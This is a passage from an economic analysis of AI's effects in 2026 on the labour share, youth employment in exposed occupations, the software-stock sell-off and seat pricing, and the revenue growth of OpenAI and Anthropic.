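Now suppose that machines also take over half of the sewing, at the same cost. Labour's share drops from 59 to about 29 per cent, although the elasticity is still 0.5. Nordhaus's condition therefore applies only to better machines in tasks that are already automated. Machines that spread to new tasks can reduce the labour share at any elasticity. This is why the labour share falls in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which assume an elasticity of 0.5. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share also rises towards 100 per cent when tasks are hard to substitute, because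 automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the shrinking cost of tasks already automated.

Wages can rise while the labour share falls, as happens in Nordhaus's simulation. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above one, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about three. With an elasticity of two, 10 per cent more AI capital cuts the labour share from 53 to roughly 52.5 per cent of output, and wages still rise.

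Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that for any ratio of capital to labour, there is a labour share that maximises wages. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But their proof assumes competitive markets. If the share falls because companies have gained the power to charge more, workers get a smaller share of output without the extra output that would make up for it.

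### Older causes of the decline

Economists have proposed many reasons for the long decline, several of them unrelated to automation. GDN Online mentions weaker trade unions and globalisation. Unions have lost members for decades, but Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Competition from Chinese factories fits that date better, since China joined the World Trade Organization that December.

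Market power is a strong candidate for explaining the fall in labour's share. If a company raises its price from $100 to $110 and still pays $60 in wages, labour's share drops from 60 to about 55 per cent. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average US firm charged 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 and 61 per cent above in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of that increase. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that the typical firm's labour share hardly fell, and that the decline came mostly from sales moving to large, profitable firms that already paid out little of their income in wages.

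*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats a warning from the economist Matthew Rognlie that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and markups rather than productive machines. The bureau's series leaves out owner-occupied homes, so housing can explain little of the fall to 52.7 per cent, but it may explain more of the fall in workers' share of all income.

Depreciation can lower labour's measured share without making owners richer. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and sets aside $10 to replace worn-out equipment. Later it relies more on computers, which soon need replacing, so it sets aside $15 and pays $57 in wages. Labour's share of output has fallen from 60 to 57 per cent, but labour's share of what is left after depreciation is still about 67 per cent. Data centres full of chips that last only a few years should have the same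 effect. But corporate profits are measured after depreciation, so depreciation can't explain why they are at a record.

Counting software as investment has a similar effect. A company with $100 of sales might pay $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for its own use. Statisticians once treated that software as a running cost, which made labour's share 60 per cent. They now count it as a $10 investment, so output is $110 and labour's share is 55 per cent, although nobody's pay has changed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, concluded that counting software, research and similar assets as investment accounts for the entire long-run decline in labour's share.

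Earlier automation is the remaining possible explanation, and the closest to what people fear from AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites two findings on it, neither of which involves generative AI. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) found that the labour share declined in many countries from the early 1980s, which is consistent with machines becoming easier to substitute for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

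These explanations can't all be fully right, because together they would account for far more than the actual decline. The size of each effect depends on the period and on how economists measure income. A slow decline could continue for another decade without AI, so it would be weak evidence of transformative change.

### What a fall caused by AI would look like

A first check is whether businesses use enough AI to explain the fall. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in 1.4 per cent of all work, weighted by wages, in mid-2026. If it had replaced the worker in every one of those cases, and all the saved wages had gone to capital, the labour share would be about 0.8 points lower than without AI:

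60% × 1.4% ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The labour share actually fell by about one point in a single year. AI often helps workers instead of replacing them, and businesses started using it well before that year, so its direct contribution must have been much smaller. Scheid attributes at least part of the decline to AI adoption. That is possible, but on these estimates AI can't be the main cause.

The AI boom could also lower the national labour share without replacing any workers. Suppose information companies pay 35 per cent of their output to workers and the rest of the economy pays 55 per cent. If the information sector grows from 5 to 8 per cent of the economy, the national labour share falls by 0.6 points, even if every company pays workers the same proportion of its output as before. Such a fall would be evidence that AI is a large and profitable business, which is consistent with gradual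 diffusion.

Economists therefore need labour shares by industry. If AI were replacing workers widely, the share should fall more within banks, insurers, law firms and other businesses that mostly buy AI than in industries that rarely use it. Output per hour in those businesses should also rise faster than hourly pay, without unusual price increases. A fall in the national share of two or three points a year for several years would be hard to attribute to the older causes, which took about a decade to lower it by seven points. The Stanford tracker's strong reading for the capital share does not test for this pattern.

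### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment may give an earlier sign than the labour share because economists can compare occupations that AI affects with others. The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford. In their first paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment by age from late 2022. To separate the effects of AI from problems at particular companies, they compared workers at the same firm whose jobs were more and less exposed to AI.

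In that paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. The absolute fall was about 6 per cent, while the number of older workers in the same jobs grew by 6 to 9 per cent. Employment adjusted much more than pay. In August 2026 the three economists put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent, in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

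Both findings can be true because the group is small. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would be about 0.4 per cent of total employment. The timing weakens the case that AI caused the gap. Like the productivity pickup, the gap began in or around 2022, when few businesses used generative AI and technology companies were already cutting back. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of this problem, but a firm that had hired too many junior programmers might stop recruiting them, while still recruiting junior salespeople, even without AI.

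*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reached a very different result in Denmark. The two economists surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in eleven exposed occupations including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They then compared workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

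Users saved only about 3 per cent of their working hours on average, and little of the gain reached their pay. Danish employers can hire and dismiss staff fairly easily, so strict employment law probably does not explain the lack of change. A bigger limitation is that the data end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks by themselves.

France's central bank reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment.

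Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 article in Head Topics. Young Canadians were finding fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure. Researchers who looked only at programmers or office assistants would have blamed AI for what seems to be a wider problem.

### Missing white-collar jobs

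The largest estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. It found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap more to employers not hiring than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

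The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed trend, whereas the fall of 700,000 is a count. Cognitive occupations, as Korinek and colleagues define them, make up 62 per cent of US employment, or roughly 100 million jobs, so the missing jobs are about 1.5 per cent of that total. Most of the gap would disappear if white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the old trend anyway, for example because firms had hired ahead of their needs in 2021 and 2022. The contrast with the rest of the economy is more persuasive, since a general slowdown would also affect other kinds of work, but high interest rates could still have hit office jobs harder.

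The gap is also small compared with the scenarios for 2030 reported by Axios, in which white-collar employment falls by about 4 per cent in the substantial case and more than 20 per cent in the extreme one.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure hiring and others measure headcount, which reacts much later. A company with 100 employees might lose 15 each year and normally replace them all, with recent graduates filling five of the vacancies. If it hires four graduates instead of five, graduate hiring falls by 20 per cent but the company shrinks by only 1 per cent. The French results would look much like this.

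Studies of people who already have jobs can entirely miss an effect on hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users, so their results are most informative about employees who adopted chatbots and much less so about graduates who were never hired. The Stanford economists would detect a fall in hiring, but they rank jobs by what AI could do and don't observe whether each employer uses it. An occupation can have high exposure to AI and be declining for other reasons.

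The results also depend on how finely industries are divided. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the same occupations across industries. Between 2022 and 2025, demand for jobs that consist mainly of carrying out tasks weakened more in sectors where more firms use AI. The link disappeared when the comparison used 198 narrower industries. The broad sectors that use AI most also use the most digital technology of every kind, and the study could not separate AI use from digital technology use in general. However, the measure of AI use for the narrower industries is crude. It is zero in 158 of the 198, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

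Together, the results fit a modest effect on the hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, with little effect so far on total employment. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar view and expect most of the change to come later. The results are consistent with both paths, because a firm adopting AI slowly and a firm about to replace most of its staff would both naturally begin by leaving junior posts empty.

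### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Economists at Goldman Sachs found in October 2026 that US industries outside manufacturing that rely more on AI have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment, according to Human Resources Director. The correlation is statistically significant but doesn't show that AI is the cause. The effect is also tiny. Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, calculated that the most exposed industries were about 10,000 jobs below their long-run trend over three months, and that hiring for AI-related construction roughly offset that shortfall.

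Company announcements suggest a larger effect on jobs. Employers cited AI in 120,136 planned job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Those AI-attributed cuts equal less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs. Labour economists doubt that AI is the real reason for many of them, since a company with disappointing sales has a motive to present layoffs as a technology strategy.

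Briggs thinks the calm may not last because automation has tended to eliminate jobs during downturns. In good times, a profitable insurer can buy AI and keep its claims staff, because reorganising the office would disrupt business and upset people. When sales fall, it has to cut costs anyway and the disruption matters less. Once business recovers, it may find it can manage without refilling the posts. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found this pattern in earlier automation, with nearly all the American jobs lost in routine occupations since the mid-1980s disappearing in or around recessions.

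If Briggs is right, steady employment during an expansion is weak evidence that AI is spreading gradually. But a recession would destroy many jobs even without AI, so the first layoffs would be hard to interpret. The recovery would be more informative, especially if banks and insurers returned to their previous output with far fewer staff while employment recovered normally in jobs that AI barely affects. The labour share is a second check. It usually rises early in a recession, when profits fall faster than pay. If it fell instead, and kept falling as the economy recovered, automation would be a much more likely explanation than it is for the record low of 2026.

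## Business software companies in 2026

Many business software companies charge for each person who uses their product, so they should notice early if banks and insurers are replacing office staff with AI. In early 2026 investors acted as if this was about to happen. An index of software companies lost a quarter of its value in six weeks, although most large vendors were still reporting higher sales.

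### The sell-off and the months after it

On 12 January, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out multi-step office tasks by itself. On 30 January, it added eleven free plugins for work such as legal review, sales and financial analysis. Four days later, S&P's software and services index fell by 4 per cent, a loss of more than $285 billion, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which is software rented out over the internet.

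The plugins themselves were a modest advance. Ford and Reinicke (2026) explain in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* that investors took even a four-paragraph announcement about legal work seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had already changed how programmers work. ServiceNow and Salesforce, two of the largest vendors, had not reported losing any customers to AI.

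Reports of the total loss vary widely. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) put it at about $830 billion over six trading days, whereas Edwards's *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (2026) put it at $2 trillion in a single week. The larger figure probably covers a longer period. If 4 per cent of the index was worth $285 billion, the whole index was worth about $7 trillion, and a $2 trillion loss would be more than a quarter of it. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* reported that a large software fund had lost 32 per cent since the previous September, which fits better with a loss of that size.

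Shares rose on 24 February, when Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from Salesforce, Intuit and other vendors instead of bypassing them. A longer recovery came later. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, reports that a software fund gained 41 per cent between April and mid-October, enough to undo a 29 per cent fall.

Share prices then began falling again. ServiceNow, whose software runs IT support and other internal services, dropped 19 per cent on 29 October after forecasting slower growth in contracted revenue. In November, Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, lost 16 per cent in a week, and ServiceNow had fallen almost 43 per cent since January, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). Salesforce fell again, by more than 10 per cent, on the evening of 2 December, while the data company Snowflake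 rose by more than 10 per cent.

### Why agents threaten seat pricing

Many vendors sell their software by the seat, meaning a subscription for one user. What a customer pays is:

seat revenue = number of employees × seats per employee × price per seat

If a company with 1,000 employees buys seats for 600 of them at $1,200 a year each, it pays the vendor $720,000 a year. The vendor earns more if the company hires more people, gives seats to a larger share of its employees or accepts a higher price. An extra user costs the vendor very little, so gross margins (the share of sales left after the cost of providing the service) can reach 80 or 90 per cent.

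Agents can reduce the number of seats a customer needs in two ways. A sales manager who used to open three programs to prepare a report can ask an agent to collect the figures, so the company keeps the manager but may cancel some of the manager's seats. An agent can also do the whole job, in which case the company needs neither the employee nor the seat. Agents also make it easier for customers to switch vendors, because an agent can learn an unfamiliar program more easily than a whole department can.

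Customers can also use AI to write their own software. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* describes how Cursor stopped paying for a system that managed its web pages and built a replacement, saving tens of thousands of dollars. Cursor is an unusual customer, though, because it makes AI coding tools. The fund manager Paul Wick told Struta (2026) in February that there was no real sign of large companies abandoning their software vendors to build their own alternatives.

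Vendors are responding with usage pricing, which charges for the work software does rather than the number of people who use it. Salesforce offers plans that charge by the conversation or by the action an agent takes. This can protect revenue when customers buy fewer seats, but each task costs the vendor money because the agent may have to call an AI model many times. In *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, 刘 (2026) reports that the consultancy BCG considers gross margins of 50 to 60 per cent acceptable for new AI products and thinks some may never reach the usual 80 to 90 per cent. BCG favours a mixture of seat and usage charges for most valuable AI products.

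### Where the money for AI comes from

A company that pays for AI might be adding to its software budget, for example by buying more data storage so that agents can search its records. It might instead be moving money from one vendor to another. AI might also make software cheaper to write, so that competition lowers prices. Or the company might pay for an agent from its wage budget because the agent does work that employees used to do.

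These possibilities should affect the software market differently:

| Measure | New spending | Moving between vendors | Lower prices | Wage budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total software spending | Rises | Changes little | Falls, unless customers buy much more | Usually rises |
| Seats per employee | Steady or rising | Fall at the losing vendor | Steady | Fall where agents take over work |
| Revenue from existing customers | Rises | Falls at the losing vendor | Falls | Rises if the vendor sells agents |
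| Prices | Steady or rising | Some discounts | Fall | Depend on wages saved and on competition |
| Profit margins | Slightly lower, since AI costs more to run | Fall at the losing vendor | Fall | Lower, but on larger sales |
| Customers' payroll relative to output | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Software spending has large effects outside the software industry only when it replaces spending on wages. American businesses spend more than half of the value they produce on pay and benefits, so a vendor competing for that money has a far larger market than one competing for software budgets. Cheaper software also helps the customers who buy it, but under Hulten's theorem the gain to the whole economy is roughly proportional to the software industry's weight in it, which is small.

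The last row matters most because new spending and wage replacement can both appear in a vendor's accounts as more revenue from existing customers. To tell them apart, economists need to know whether the customers now employ fewer people for the same amount of work.

### An agent that replaces 300 support workers

Suppose a company employs 300 customer support workers, each of whom costs $50,000 a year in wages and $1,200 in software seats. If it replaces them all with an AI agent, it saves $15 million a year in wages, and its software vendor loses $360,000 in seat revenue. If the vendor also supplies the agent and charges a tenth of the wages saved, it earns $1.5 million, more than four times what it lost.

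The vendor's profit grows more slowly than its sales. With gross margins of 85 per cent on seats and 55 per cent on the agent, its gross profit rises from about $0.31 million to $0.83 million. The customer gains far more. After paying for the agent, it is $13.86 million better off each year, which it can keep as profit or pass on in lower prices. (If 60 of the 300 workers stayed to handle difficult cases, all the savings, losses and fees would be a fifth smaller.)

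If another company supplies the agent, the old vendor loses $360,000. Its shares might fall even though the customer now spends $1.14 million more on software. Established vendors' revenue can therefore fall while the market grows.

The fee of a tenth is an assumption, and competition could push it down. At a gross margin of 55 per cent, the agent costs $675,000 a year to run, so rivals could cut their price almost to that level. If cheaper AI models then reduced the running cost by two thirds, the price could fall to about $225,000. The customer would be spending less on software than it used to pay for seats, even though AI was doing the work of 300 people. AI could therefore have large effects on employment even if software sales were weak.

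### Snowflake, Salesforce and C3.ai

Three vendors with different ways of charging reported their results for August to October on the same evening, 2 December:

| | Snowflake | Salesforce | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | Data storage and analysis | Sales and customer service software | AI applications for businesses |
| Pricing | Usage | Mostly seats, with some usage | Moving from large contracts to usage |
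| Revenue | $1.74 billion | $11.63 billion | $53.2 million |
| Growth over the year (%) | 43 | 13 | −29 |
| Share price that evening (%) | Up more than 10 | Down more than 10 | Down about 19 |

Snowflake's product revenue, which excludes services such as consulting, grew by 45 per cent, the fourth quarter in a row in which growth sped up. Its net revenue retention was 129 per cent, which means that for every $100 customers paid a year earlier, the same customers now paid $129. Existing customers therefore account for roughly two thirds of the growth. 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, says AI has raised demand for the company's data platform by bringing in new users and leading existing customers to use it more.

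Snowflake's results are most consistent with new spending. Companies need their data in one place before an AI agent can use it, and Snowflake charges them for each additional search or calculation. Some of the money may have come from rival data companies, but the results contain no evidence that it came from wages.

AI has also made Snowflake's sales less profitable. Its adjusted gross margin on products fell from 76 to 72.6 per cent over the year, which implies that the cost of providing them rose by about two thirds while sales rose by 45 per cent. The company attributes part of the decline to AI work and says it is putting adoption ahead of margins for now. *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers' future commitments grew by 21 per cent, more slowly than sales. Customers can also cut back quickly under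 usage pricing, so some of the recent growth could reverse if their AI experiments disappoint them.

Salesforce is a better test of seat pricing. Its revenue grew 13 per cent, but that includes $470 million from Informatica, a data management company it had bought, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, growth was about 9 per cent. Salesforce expects total growth of 8 to 10 per cent in the next quarter. Most of the apparent slowdown probably comes from the acquisition, since the year-earlier figures will by then also include Informatica.

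Nine per cent growth is inconsistent with customers cancelling many seats, unless price rises or other products are making up for the loss. Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3 to 22.8 per cent, which is also evidence against a price war, although its free cash flow fell by a third. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, described seats as "durable", but he has an interest in saying so. The figures are at least as consistent with a mature business losing some potential growth to other vendors as with one whose customers are replacing staff.

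Salesforce is also preparing for customers who use its software through someone else's AI agent. It has connected its products to OpenAI's ChatGPT and is exploring charging for that service by usage. It has also bought or agreed to buy three companies for about $12 billion. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) lists them as Fin and Cresta, which automate customer service, and Braze, a marketing company. Revenue from these purchases could again make Salesforce's growth look faster than it is.

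C3.ai has sold AI applications for years, yet it had the worst results of the three. It is replacing large, slowly negotiated contracts with C3 Code, a product that customers can sign up for online, starting at $1,000 a month. *C3.ai Stock Plunges 19% After Hours as It Pulls Its Full-Year Forecast* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many customers the new product has. C3.ai would need about 7,300 customers paying the starting price to make up for the $21.9 million fall in quarterly revenue.

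Customers may be moving to newer AI products, or cheaper AI coding tools may have reduced what they will pay for ready-made applications. But much of the fall could come from the change of business model. C3.ai also has less than half a per cent of Salesforce's revenue, so its troubles are weak evidence about the software market as a whole.

The Information's *Why Snowflake Is Winning the AI Trade and Salesforce Isn't* attributes the contrast between the two companies to the business models they started with. Much of that contrast would exist whether AI was adding to software markets or transforming the economy. Even agents that only fetch data and write reports, without replacing any workers, would increase Snowflake's sales.

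ServiceNow's October results show that use of AI agents can grow long before total revenue changes. *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that customers' use of the company's AI agents had grown more than thirteenfold in a year. ServiceNow raised its 2026 target for yearly AI contracts to $1.7 billion, about a tenth of its current sales. But it expected growth in contracted revenue to slow from 21 to 18.5 per cent, partly because some customers had renewed early.

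### Rising software prices

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features. This is evidence that falling prices are not the main effect of AI in 2026, but rising prices also make revenue harder to interpret. If a vendor raises its price per seat by 11 per cent and customers cancel a tenth of their seats, revenue barely changes.

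Added features are also hard to account for in price indices. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant and raises the price of a seat from $100 to $120. If the assistant is worth $20 to customers, they are paying the same as before for what they get, and statisticians should record no inflation. If nobody uses it, the whole increase is inflation. The assistant's value is usually between zero and $20 and is hard to measure.

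Carollo and colleagues also count AI developers as part of the software industry, and these companies already produce a noticeable share of its output, so the industry's total can grow quickly while older vendors stagnate. To see whether AI is adding to software spending or moving it from older vendors to AI developers, economists would have to measure the two groups separately and remove payments between them, because a software vendor that buys access to an AI model passes some of its customers' money on to the model's developer.

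### Gartner's $234 billion at risk

In the most widely quoted estimate of the threat, the research firm Gartner (2026) expects agents to put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, or roughly 20 per cent of spending on applications sold as SaaS. This is because an agent that works across several programs reduces the need for people to open each one.

The percentage is easier to use than the dollar amount, because Gartner doesn't make clear whether the $234 billion is for one year or the whole period to 2030. The market could lose a fifth of its spending and still grow. Gartner expects software spending to grow by roughly 12 per cent a year through 2030, according to Channel Dive. If application spending grew at that rate, $100 in 2026 would become $157 in 2030. Taking away a fifth would leave $126, which is growth of about 6 per cent a year.

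That calculation assumes the exposed spending disappears, which Gartner does not expect. It expects established vendors to replace some of their own older products and lose other business to new companies. It also expects good results from agents to lead to extra budgets. The estimate therefore mainly covers money moving within the software industry, and it doesn't show how much of the extra money would come from wages.

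Gartner's more optimistic forecasts have a similar problem. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that spending on supply chain software with agents would rise from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030. This includes software with AI assistants and simple agents, so if a vendor adds an assistant to an existing program, a customer's renewal may count towards the increase even if the customer spends no more than before. In an earlier best-case scenario from Gartner, agents would bring in more than $450 billion by 2035, about 30 per cent of application software revenue. Subtracting the $234 billion from that figure would not give the net effect of agents, because the two estimates cover different years and may count some of the same money.

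Software vendors and their customers have more reason to buy Gartner's advice if they expect an upheaval. Gartner calls the change a "metamorphosis" rather than an apocalypse. Gartner's estimate would be compatible with gradual diffusion even if all of it proved correct.

### Why share prices are a weak guide

Small changes in expectations can cause large changes in share prices. A simple valuation formula is:

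share price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − expected growth)

A share that will pay $1 next year is worth $25 if investors require a 9 per cent return and expect payouts to grow by 5 per cent a year. If they lower their growth forecast to 4 per cent, its value falls to $20. Raising the required return to 10 per cent instead would have the same effect. A drop of one fifth, not much less than the index lost in early 2026, can therefore happen without investors believing that software companies are about to collapse.

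Software companies also had problems that AI did not cause. Struta describes their growth slowing from about 30 per cent a year in 2021–22, and their payments to staff in shares more than doubling since 2019. Job cuts at large companies were already reducing the number of software seats. Customers were also spending more of their technology budgets on AI, which is consistent with money moving between vendors.

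Trading can exaggerate changes in expectations. When prices fall, some investors sell because others are selling, and those who have borrowed to invest may have to sell too. Carew and McGee (2026), in *Momentum, leveraged trading keep software stocks on roller coaster*, report that investors blame such strategies for amplifying the year's swings. In February, the advertising software company AppLovin lost 19.7 per cent of its value despite reporting a higher profit than analysts expected, according to Fortune (2026). Salesforce's December revenue forecast was only about 1 per cent below analysts' expectations, but its shares fell by more than 10 per cent.

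Software shares can fall for opposite reasons at different times. In February, investors worried that AI would work well enough to replace business software. *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* (Moadel, 2026) reports that by mid-October the shares were falling because investors questioned who would pay for the AI build-out. Vivek Arya of Bank of America had already pointed out the tension between these fears in February, when shares in data-centre owners and software companies were both falling. Dubach concludes that the two fears cannot both be right.

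The fears that AI will replace software and that AI investment will disappoint could both prove correct if competition made AI so cheap that it undercut software vendors and left data-centre owners with poor returns. Shares of both groups can also fall if investors simply see some chance of each outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank argued that nobody knew who the long-term winners would be, although the previous October's prices had implied that almost every technology company would be one.

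Even an accurate share price measures only the profits investors expect a company to keep. Software shares could fall because new vendors are taking business from old ones, which would be gradual diffusion, or because cheap agents are replacing office workers throughout the economy. Shares could also rise in either case if established vendors sold the agents. In the example of the support workers, most of the gain goes to the company that replaced them, so the software vendor's share price would reflect only a small part of it.

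## Revenue and output of the AI developers

The revenue of the companies that build frontier AI models is a more direct measure of demand for AI than the revenue of older software vendors, which can lose sales while their customers spend more on AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the run rates of the two market leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure, so a company that earned $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion.

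| Date | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Yearly pace of growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | – |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5-fold |

OpenAI and Anthropic together more than tripled their revenue in under eight months, whereas technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. Combining the two companies' revenue removes the effect of customers switching from one to the other. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $65 billion at the end of July, and some of that business would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

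### How far to trust the run rates

No accounting rule defines a run rate. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, then adds the results, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of usage. Both methods assume customers will keep buying at the latest rate for a year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges and that many customers can cut their use with little or no notice.

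Anthropic's run rates seem to have described its actual sales fairly well, judging by the accounts it published before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion at a yearly rate, close to the May run rate of $47 billion that Fortune (2026) reported. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, slightly above the July run rate.

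Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some comparable sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's figure by about 6 to 10 per cent. The combined run rate in August would then be $99–101 billion instead of $105 billion, which hardly changes the growth rate.

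Some of the revenue also comes from other AI companies. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Those sales are real, but they don't show that banks or hospitals have found a use for AI.

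### Growth slowed in the second half of 2026

The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. You and Bye caution that the dates and amounts are too uncertain for precise comparisons. Anthropic's quarterly accounts show the slowdown more clearly:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Increase ($ billion) | Increase (%) |
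|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | – | – |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.8 | 144 |
| Third | 17.0 | 5.4 | 47 |

Anthropic's revenue grew by less in the third quarter than in the second, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Still, it grew 47 per cent, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year if it continued. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52 per cent, so they explain little of the slowdown.

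In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown in Anthropic's growth on several models that users disliked and stronger competition from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. He expected growth to pick up again, but the investment research firm Sacra estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that the company's run rate rose only from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That pace would multiply revenue by 2.3 in a year. Anthropic told investors to expect its growth rate to decline over time.

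OpenAI's growth seems to have stopped, at least temporarily. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. Both articles attribute the slowdown at least partly to customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October.

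Anthropic's estimated $80 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to about $130 billion. The total has more than quadrupled since the start of 2026, but since August it has grown at an annual rate of only about 2.3-fold. Part of that slowdown may be business lost to Google, whose newest model has been gaining users. You and Bye report that the research newsletter Exponential View estimated the run rate of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion in June and close to $200 billion by late August. If the industry total kept growing quickly while OpenAI stagnated, customers would merely be changing suppliers.

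### How long until AI revenue outgrows the software budget

You and Bye calculate that AI revenue would match the present world economy in about six years if it kept growing threefold a year. The time to reach any target is:

years = ln(target ÷ current run rate) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

World output is about $110 trillion a year. For a nearer target, Fried quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who says that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Starting from $105 billion in August 2026, the results are:

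| Yearly growth | Years to reach business software spending | Years to reach world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.6 | 17 |
| 2-fold | 3.8 | 10 |
| 2.3-fold (pace since August) | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 4.7-fold (pace of 2025) | 1.7 | 4.5 |

With threefold growth, the two companies' revenue would pass today's business software spending around the start of 2029. If software spending grew by 12 per cent a year, as Gartner expects, their revenue would pass it a few months later.

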